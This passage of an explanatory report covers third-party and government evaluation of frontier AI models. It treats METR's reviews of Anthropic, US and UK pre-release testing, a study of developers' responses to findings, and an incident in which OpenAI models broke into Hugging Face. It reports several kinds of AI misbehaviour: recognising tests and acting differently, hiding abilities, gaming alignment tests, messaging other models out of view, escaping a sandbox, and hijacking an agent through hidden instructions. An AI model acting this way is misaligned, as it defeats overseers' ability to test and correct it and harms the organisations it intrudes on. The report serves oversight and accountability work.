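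METR's reason for agreeing also affects how long the conclusion holds. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model if the company keeps improving them, but limited ability is reassuring only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 seven weeks before the review came out. METR also found signs that the margin was already narrow in another area, automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

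METR had reacted similarly to an earlier Anthropic report, the February 2026 edition. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR shared Anthropic's view of the risk but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic could mean that the risk really was low each time or, as a sceptic might suspect, that METR tends to agree whatever the evidence. The reviews would be easier to judge if METR stated in advance what evidence would make it disagree.

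### What a reader of the public report would have got wrong

Someone who read only the public report would have reached the same overall rating as METR but put too much trust in Anthropic's monitoring. After reading the withheld examples, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public appendix has a section on important limitations, but even a careful reader could not have learned the withheld examples from the public report.

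Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the redacted details, and future models might also learn from a detailed account of what a monitor missed. But security redactions tend to make a company look better, even when it makes them honestly, because the details most dangerous to publish often describe weaknesses. Readers should probably assume that a redacted passage about safeguards is less reassuring than the text around it.

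The reader might also have misjudged what the low rating depended on. Anthropic spends about nine pages on whether its models could do harm unnoticed, and more than 20 on whether they have hidden faults and whether safeguards would contain them. Page counts are a crude guide to an argument's importance, but most people would finish the section thinking that the rating depended mainly on alignment and safeguards.

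Attentive readers could have caught some of the problems before METR published its review. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. A reader who took these limitations seriously would have had doubts about the method.

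The review has limited use for the bank that wants help with complaints. Anthropic considers a catastrophe from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with one from its own internal use, and the report doesn't cover errors such as misquoted interest rates. The review also came out more than three months after the date the report describes. But a bank that planned to let a model take actions in its systems could have learned from the review to keep its own logs, limit the model's permissions, and not count on the developer to notice when something goes wrong.

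### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Five days before the review came out, it had announced new terms for later reviews. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access" and that it wanted outsiders to understand its systems as well as the company itself did. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had begun talks with Hugging Face and others.

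Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

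The first results showed how much that exception matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

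METR's lightweight October review showed readers everything METR wanted to tell them. In November METR had seen much more, but readers had to take more on trust. This is a trade-off, since an evaluator with deep access will learn more secrets. Anthropic no longer has a veto, and METR can now say what is missing. Both changes are improvements, but neither lets readers check METR's reasoning.

### What each level of access can establish

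Outside testing can mean anything from a few days with a public chatbot to months in the developer's offices.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product behaves and what it refuses | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking it |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | How the model behaves in the developer's own work |
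| Internal records | Whether the logs and full results support a claim | Whatever the developer did not record or hand over |
| Staff and internal tools | What the records mean, and which problems never reached a report | Whatever the staff don't know about the model |

Evaluators can do some useful work with only public access. The public evidence listed in METR's March review included METR's own measurements of how long a software task several Claude models could complete. But an evaluator would need Anthropic's records to check how often a model works around its controls inside the company, and would probably have to ask staff which activity the monitors covered.

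The wider levels of access are still uncommon. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes access to internal models and non-public information at four companies, and one researcher's weeks of work inside Anthropic. Time is also a limit, since an evaluator with two days must choose a few tests without knowing whether they are the right ones. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) also reports gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, found during a three-week test with deep access.

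An outside review can be useful before it begins, because people often find their own mistakes while preparing for an audit. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into other organizations' systems during tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

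### Models that recognize tests

Better access does not solve every problem, because the science of testing has its own limits. The most awkward is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, report direct evidence that frontier models can do this and can sometimes work out what a test is for.

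Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. It recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. In general:

measured rate = true rate × share of tests that the model does not recognize

Running more tests will make the 0.2% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 1%. If the model recognizes every test, testers will measure zero no matter how badly it behaves elsewhere.

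METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6 mainly because it thought test recognition might weaken the alignment assessment, an important part of Anthropic's case. By August, Anthropic was listing the same problem among the limitations of its own report.

Evaluators can respond by building tests out of real tasks, so that there are fewer signs of a test to recognize, or by comparing test results with records of ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they also need "white-box" access, meaning the ability to study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. A researcher might then find signs that a model has identified a test even when its output doesn't mention this. None of these methods is foolproof, and most need more access than outsiders usually get.

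Tests of ability have a different weakness, in that low scores are usually weaker evidence than high ones. A model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can do it, provided it hadn't seen the answer in training, but one that fails may be either unable to do the task or deliberately underperforming. METR's October conclusion relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and the evidence for those limits would be weaker if a model were hiding what it could do. That seems unlikely for the July models, but the argument will become harder to make as models improve.

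An outside test can therefore show that a fault exists or that a particular claim is false, but it is much worse at showing that there are no problems. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. METR seems to have avoided both mistakes in October, when it used imperfect evidence to reach a best guess and was clear about how little that evidence could rule out.

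### Whether access produces evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, sees outside assessments as an addition to a developer's own work. The October review did well by that standard because it gave Anthropic a second opinion, identified weak points in the argument, and made public something new about the company's monitoring.

A sceptic could reply that a second opinion is worth little if nobody can check it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful now that companies have promised them access. When a developer announces that six outsiders have desks in its building, readers learn only that the outsiders could have found a problem, not what they looked at, whether they had the skill to understand it, or what would have counted as a bad result. EconoTimes reports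 that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The objection is right about announcements, but redacted reviews still have some value. A reader of the November assessment has METR's word, its reputation, and a list of what is missing. That is weaker than the evidence but stronger than the developer's word alone, as long as METR is competent and independent.

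METR's independence is in dispute. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that accountants with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. It also matters who pays the evaluators and who, if anyone, licenses them.

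METR harshly criticized the August report, which is some evidence that friendships have not kept it from speaking out. Its reviewers could still have a subtler bias, such as being too ready to believe that people they know and like are mostly right about the risk. A second evaluator with no such ties could test for this by reviewing the same internal report.

Gyges' objection about power is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisor home for being too critical, whereas METR, Gyges argues, has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

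## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

METR can criticize Anthropic but has no power to stop it from selling a model, whereas a government can have that power. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some models before release. But buyers have learned little from these tests and restrictions, because a government can test a model or take it off the market without publishing what it found.

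### The June order and two interventions

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for seeing powerful models early. It deals with one danger, the help a model could give to cyberattackers, and works in three steps:

1. Agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
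2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, so ordinary customers could wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as time before public release. Defense One (2026) reported that the period was 90 days in an earlier outline. The order also rules out using this section to create compulsory licensing, and the White House said in a social media post, quoted by PBS, that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

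Ten days later, just after Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

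Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government did not publish the directive. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the problem justified the response. Both models returned on 1 July.

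A bank that had started using Fable 5 to draft replies to complaints would have lost access to it on a Friday night. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a bank with a tested fallback could have switched. Reading the model card more closely would not have helped. The bank would have known from the withdrawal that the government was worried about hacking, but not whether its own installation was at risk.

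Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created involuntary licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later took the same view of the finished framework.

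The order does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require approval before release without a statute, and the order invokes none. But the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's product, and two weeks later a request to OpenAI was enough. A company has trouble refusing a voluntary request so soon after the government has acted against its rival.

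Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review period could delay companies' access to new models. Some smaller buyers might benefit, since the order also tells agencies to help community banks and rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These tools would help a bank defend its network, but they would not help it choose a model for its complaints department.

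### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Fortune added that the administration had no plan to publish it and that much of the industry did not know which models it covered. Reports suggested that it covers only closed models, which would exclude open-weight models.

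The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the rules to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly suggested changes, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. These companies therefore helped to shape the rules for examining their own models, while their customers and smaller rivals could not read them.

The order explains only some of this secrecy. It classifies the hacking test and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records in August, and sued for them on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

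On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for that document, which protect classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged communications within or between agencies. The third exemption is surprising because, according to Semafor, the White House had already previewed the framework to selected companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

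*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September the US president published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### What the American centre tests and publishes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was testing models before the June order. In autumn 2026, CAISI took a new name that fits the president's preference for calling AI "super intelligence".

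According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also looks for security flaws and hidden behaviour in foreign models. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. The terms of the agreements are hard to check. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre had removed documentation about its testing agreements.

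In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, though it was expected to keep testing internally, according to Gizmodo. NIST lists later assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the order, if it existed, was either narrower than the report suggested or did not last. In November the centre also published NIST's draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

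Every individual model in the centre's listed 2026 assessments is Chinese, so a bank choosing between an American and a Chinese model could read the US government's view of only the Chinese one. That view is still useful to a buyer. In 2025 the centre warned in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that security weaknesses could affect companies building on DeepSeek's models. In 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). But the centre's mission also includes promoting American dominance in international standards, so it has an interest in how such comparisons turn out.

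The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. According to Khanna's letter, one was ousted after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download it by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, so a company planning to run the model itself could have read the results before downloading it.

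The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking through it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable models |
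|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Not stated in the text |
| Flaws that led to running any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated in the text | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not stated in the text | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table compares what the models can do. Customers would find the American models more restricted, because the versions on sale have those safeguards on.

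The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so real attacks would be harder. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is probably a better guide.

The assessment leaves buyers to compare these results with Moonshot's own claims. They would need to do so carefully, because the same ExploitBench run gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% for partial progress and zero for complete attacks, and a model card could accurately report either. Before comparing Kimi K3's 32% with Astra's 100% on the same benchmark, a buyer would have to check that the testers had counted the same thing and allowed similar amounts of computing.

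Based on one finding, a bank that wants to run Kimi K3 on its own servers should not rely on the model to refuse an attacker's instructions, and should limit what the model can access.

### How the American and British arrangements differ

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 without a law giving it powers over developers, so it depends on their cooperation to see models before release. It studies dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and tests whether safeguards hold. In the United States, the White House framework and CAISI have different legal origins and test different things.

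| | White House framework | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order; developers volunteer | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before release by agreement; also after release | Before release by agreement; also after release |
| Scope | Hacking ability | Hacking, biology, chemical weapons; foreign models | Hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards |
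| Power to stop a release | None in the order | None of its own | None of its own |
| Publication | The government has refused to release the framework | Assessments of Chinese models; testing guidance | Some results, including the Kimi K3 test; general research |

Neither the American nor the British institute can block a model. The US Commerce Department could, through export controls, but the power it used includes no set test for a model to pass and doesn't require the department to explain the result to customers. In the European Union, the AI Office has legal powers over developers, but the public still gets only summaries of what companies submit.

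### Whether governments should publish a summary

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem, and published test questions could end up in training data.

Testing in both countries also depends on developers' goodwill, because access is voluntary. Developers give the government access to an unreleased product, and the June order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. A company that expects bad publicity might refuse the next test, and the government would then lose its early warning, so the institutes have to take this risk seriously.

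These reasons apply more to test results than to the rules for testing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organizations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements and basic procedures made public. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' position. The security argument is weak here because the government can describe how it reviews models without revealing a flaw in any of them.

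In June the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", noting that its earlier work helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The Kimi K3 assessment shows how results can be published without giving instructions for an attack, as it reports only that the safeguards failed.

However, that example does not resolve the worry about goodwill, because the US government had little to lose by embarrassing a Chinese company. An older entry in NIST's list is better evidence. Before CAISI got its present mission in June 2025, its predecessor and the British institute jointly tested a model before its release and published the results. They could evidently publish without ending cooperation, although models were much worse at hacking then, so the results were less sensitive.

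A short summary could give the model's exact version, the risks tested, how many days the testing lasted, and whether the testers had seen a version without safeguards. None of this would help an attacker much. Stating whether serious concerns remained at release would be riskier, since attackers would learn from a "yes" where to look. If the government published the answer only when no serious concerns remained, readers would soon learn to treat silence as a "yes", much as buyers assume the worst when a seller doesn't make a claim that would be easy to check.

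A fixed rule would reduce this problem. The government could publish the same basic facts about every model a few weeks after release, and include findings only if the developer had fixed the fault. Companies could still refuse to take part, so making the rule dependable would probably require a law. Anthropic has said it would accept a legal process for blocking unsafe releases if it were "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

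Even a full summary of the government's tests would not show how well a model answers complaints, but it would help a bank interpret a model card that mentions those tests. The bank could see, for example, that the testers had spent three days on hacking and had examined nothing else.

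## How developers respond to outside findings

A government institute or an evaluation group such as METR can find a serious fault in a model, but usually only the developer can fix it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler counted how often developers had publicly responded to such findings. Only about one serious finding in seven had led to a response that met their definition.

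### How the researchers counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, some of which give a developer nothing to fix. Such a finding might be that a model is bad at planning laboratory experiments, or that models in general are getting better at hacking.

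The researchers therefore kept only adverse findings that rested on evidence about an identifiable model or developer and that might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

The researchers based the list on the companies' own frameworks, so a company can't easily dismiss it as a campaigner's view of what is dangerous. But those frameworks mostly leave out ordinary errors, so the study barely covers them.

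The researchers counted a response only if it was proportionate and publicly documented. The company had to describe a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks often fail when people write in Welsh. The company could reply in several ways:

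| Company's reply | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It thanks the evaluator and promises to look into the problem | No | It has not changed anything |
| It fixes the fault and tells nobody | No | The public can't see the fix |
| It announces better safeguards in many languages but doesn't mention the finding | No | Readers can't tell what prompted the change |
| It explains why it thinks the finding doesn't matter | No | It has not changed anything |
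| It credits the evaluator but only adds a line to its terms of use | Probably not | The measure is too small for the risk |
| It credits the evaluator and announces a new safeguard for Welsh | Yes | The measure is specific, public and attributed |

Of the 179 serious findings, 154 (86%) had no response that met the definition. The researchers also documented policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. A company that ignored an outside finding therefore ran little risk of a government order about it.

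### Two findings with different outcomes

Testers at CAISI, the American testing centre, got past the protections on OpenAI's systems in about half of their attempts by combining conventional security flaws with hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. They used ChatGPT Agent, the OpenAI product that operates software for its users, to help find the flaws. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day. It credited CAISI publicly and described the attack in general terms, so its response would probably meet the Belfer definition.

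Several things made this fault easier to fix than most. CAISI was already working with OpenAI and knew whom to tell. Each attempt at the attack either succeeded or failed, so OpenAI's engineers could check whether they had blocked it. Because OpenAI runs the product on its own servers, one repair could protect every customer. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to act quickly, since few people would pay for an agent that a stranger could take over.

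The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had less success with a broader finding. It had criticized AI companies for lacking safety requirements and tools for businesses that build on their models, and had recommended changes. Six months later it reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. None had made the changes, according to the center's *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*.

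This finding was about company policies, not a model's test behavior, and a company might reasonably disagree with a think tank about what its policies should contain. But no engineer could have closed the gap in a day, and stricter requirements might have put off paying customers. The companies also had no duty to reply, and a bank reading their policies could not have told whether they had rejected the advice or never considered it.

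A company can also help readers by explaining why it disagrees with outside findings. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it trained the model to be more dangerous to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the rest. The Belfer definition would not count a reasoned refusal as a response, but a buyer can read the reasons and judge whether they are sound.

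### What the 86% does and doesn't measure

The main weakness of the 86% figure is that a silent fix counts as no response. Suppose developers quietly fixed half of the 154 faults. They would then have dealt with 25 + 77 = 102 of the 179, or 57%. If they quietly fixed a share *s* of the 154, then:

share of serious findings dealt with = (25 + 154*s*) ÷ 179

Nobody outside the companies knows *s*, so the share of serious faults that have been fixed could be anywhere from 14% to 100%, and the study doesn't show that 86% remain. The Belfer Center researchers claim only that there is "limited public evidence" of developers consistently responding in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

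Unannounced fixes are probably common. Developers replace their models every few months, and the new training may remove an old fault even if nobody intended it to. A detailed announcement could help attackers or an injured customer's lawyers. Customers of a hosted model don't have to install a fix, so the developer has less need to tell them about it. Some of the most recent findings were only about three months old when the study came out, so companies may still have been working on them.

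Other faults never become public. OpenAI makes outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and its sample contract treats results from unreleased models as confidential, so an assessor needs written approval to publish them. If an assessor finds a fault before release and OpenAI fixes it, the public may never hear about the fault or the fix. The Belfer count would omit such successes, along with any undisclosed faults that OpenAI knew about and left alone.

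The study could also overstate how much developers have fixed, because the measures they announce may not work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game tests of alignment. A developer could similarly respond to an outside finding by training the model on the evaluator's own examples. The model might then pass a repeat of the test but fail a slightly different one.

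So the 86% figure is weak evidence about how safe the models are, but much better evidence about accountability, because buyers can't rely on a repair they have no way of knowing about. The need for secrecy only partly excuses the companies, since software makers routinely publish notices of security flaws they have fixed and credit the people who found them, usually without explaining how to carry out the attack.

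The developers' internal records could settle much of the question, because they should show when staff received each finding and what changes followed. Outsiders could also repeat the original tests on the models now on sale, and a sample would be enough. If they picked 50 of the 154 findings at random and found that developers had fixed 20, the true share would probably be between about 29% and 51%. If the 25 documented measures also worked, developers would have dealt with between about 39% and 58% of all 179 findings.

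If a model is no longer available, the testers would have to test its successor. That would show whether the danger remained, which is mostly what buyers need to know, but not whether the original finding contributed to its removal.

### What oversight bodies in other industries can do

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation organizations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that developers might respond more consistently if AI had similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. The American examples below, which do not come from the study, show some powers that AI evaluators usually lack.

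| Industry | Body | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Food and Drug Administration | Inspect a factory, and order a recall if the company refuses to hold one |
| Drugs | Food and Drug Administration | Keep a new drug off the market until the maker shows that it is safe and effective |
| Energy | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Station its own inspectors at nuclear plants, and order a plant to shut down |
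| Transport | Federal Aviation Administration | Ground a type of aircraft until the maker fixes it |
| Finance | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Inspect accounting firms, and publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls if it doesn't fix them within a year |

Outside evaluators such as METR and university laboratories can't require a developer to correct a model or take it off the market. The EU's AI Office can require corrective measures, and the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, but neither agency has to act when an outside evaluator reports a fault.

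Evaluators' access, one of the five mechanisms, has recently improved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The commentator Leicht complains that evaluators whom developers invited to investigate an incident got only six days.

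Access helps evaluators find faults, but it doesn't oblige developers to fix them, and even compulsory testing might not. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The institute pointed out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

The National Transportation Safety Board is one of the more useful precedents. It investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, but it can't make anyone carry them out. However, when it sends a recommendation to the US Department of Transportation, the law requires the department to reply within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses. Aircraft makers don't have this duty.

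A similar duty on AI developers would cost little compared with a licensing system. For each of the 154 findings, the developer would have to state on record that it had fixed the fault, was working on it, or disagreed for stated reasons. It could give sensitive details to a regulator and publish the rest. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether the evaluator or the company was right, which matters while the science of testing is still developing. A company could still give vague answers, so someone would have to check them.

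The comparison with other industries has limits. An inspector who finds listeria in cheese can point to an agreed test and a clear rule, but AI companies, as Cotra observes, don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. The NTIA, a US government agency, looked at similar oversight models in 2024. One commenter called financial reporting a "valuable skeleton" for AI accountability, but the agency warned that such evaluations, like ESG ratings, may not give comparable results.

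The stronger powers, such as recalling a product that millions of people use, would have to go to a government, or to a body that a government licenses and can hold to account. Few people would want a small non-profit to have them, however good its researchers are.

### What to ask when a card mentions outside testing

Outside testing makes up a minority of the testing in model cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 cards to whoever ran them, and found that 68% were the developers' own. If a bank reads that outside experts tested the model it wants to use for complaints, it could ask the supplier these questions:

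1. Who tested the model, and who paid them? Developers fund some of the outsiders who evaluate their models. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the terms matter. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result.

2. Which version did they test? *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outsiders mostly tested models with the safeguards already on. OpenAI says that cybersecurity and biology testers had GPT-5 both with and without safeguards. The bank should also ask whether the developer has changed the model since the test.

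3. What did they look for, and how long did they have? *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

4. Who decided what they could publish? If the developer had to approve the report, the bank should ask whether it removed anything or blocked any other reports.

5. What did the developer change because of each serious finding? If it changed nothing, it should be able to explain why.

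6. Did the testers try again after the fix? A fresh test with new examples is better evidence than a repeat of the old one.

Many suppliers will probably find the last two questions the hardest. Staufer and colleagues argue that evaluations can be effective only if companies build them into their decisions. A supplier that can name a specific change has at least some evidence that it does so.

The bank should also ask how it will hear about faults that outsiders find after it signs the contract. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that researchers don't always know whom to tell, because a flaw in one model can affect every business that has built on it. A researcher may tell the developer without knowing that the bank uses the model.

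If the supplier can't say whether it fixed a published fault, the bank may be able to test for it. For instance, if researchers have shown that a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the bank can hide a harmless instruction in a dummy complaint and see whether the model follows it.

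## Incident reporting after AI models broke into outside companies

Some faults in a model are discovered only after the model has harmed someone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. California already had a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents, but a state official concluded that it did not cover OpenAI's case.

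### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI published a short account on 21 July and a much fuller one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The dates below come from the fuller account.

- Late May: An OpenAI team noticed a model leaving messages for other models and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.
- 5 July: The models' activity had crashed a piece of internal software, and OpenAI's security team began a response. Its leaders did not know that the models were exchanging messages. The team fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the software, and the tests resumed.
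- 10–12 July: The models broke into Hugging Face. Over several days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in publicly.
- 19 July: An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected that activity with the break-in.
- 21 July: OpenAI, having notified Hugging Face, disclosed its role.

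Hugging Face therefore found the break-in, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had got into four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

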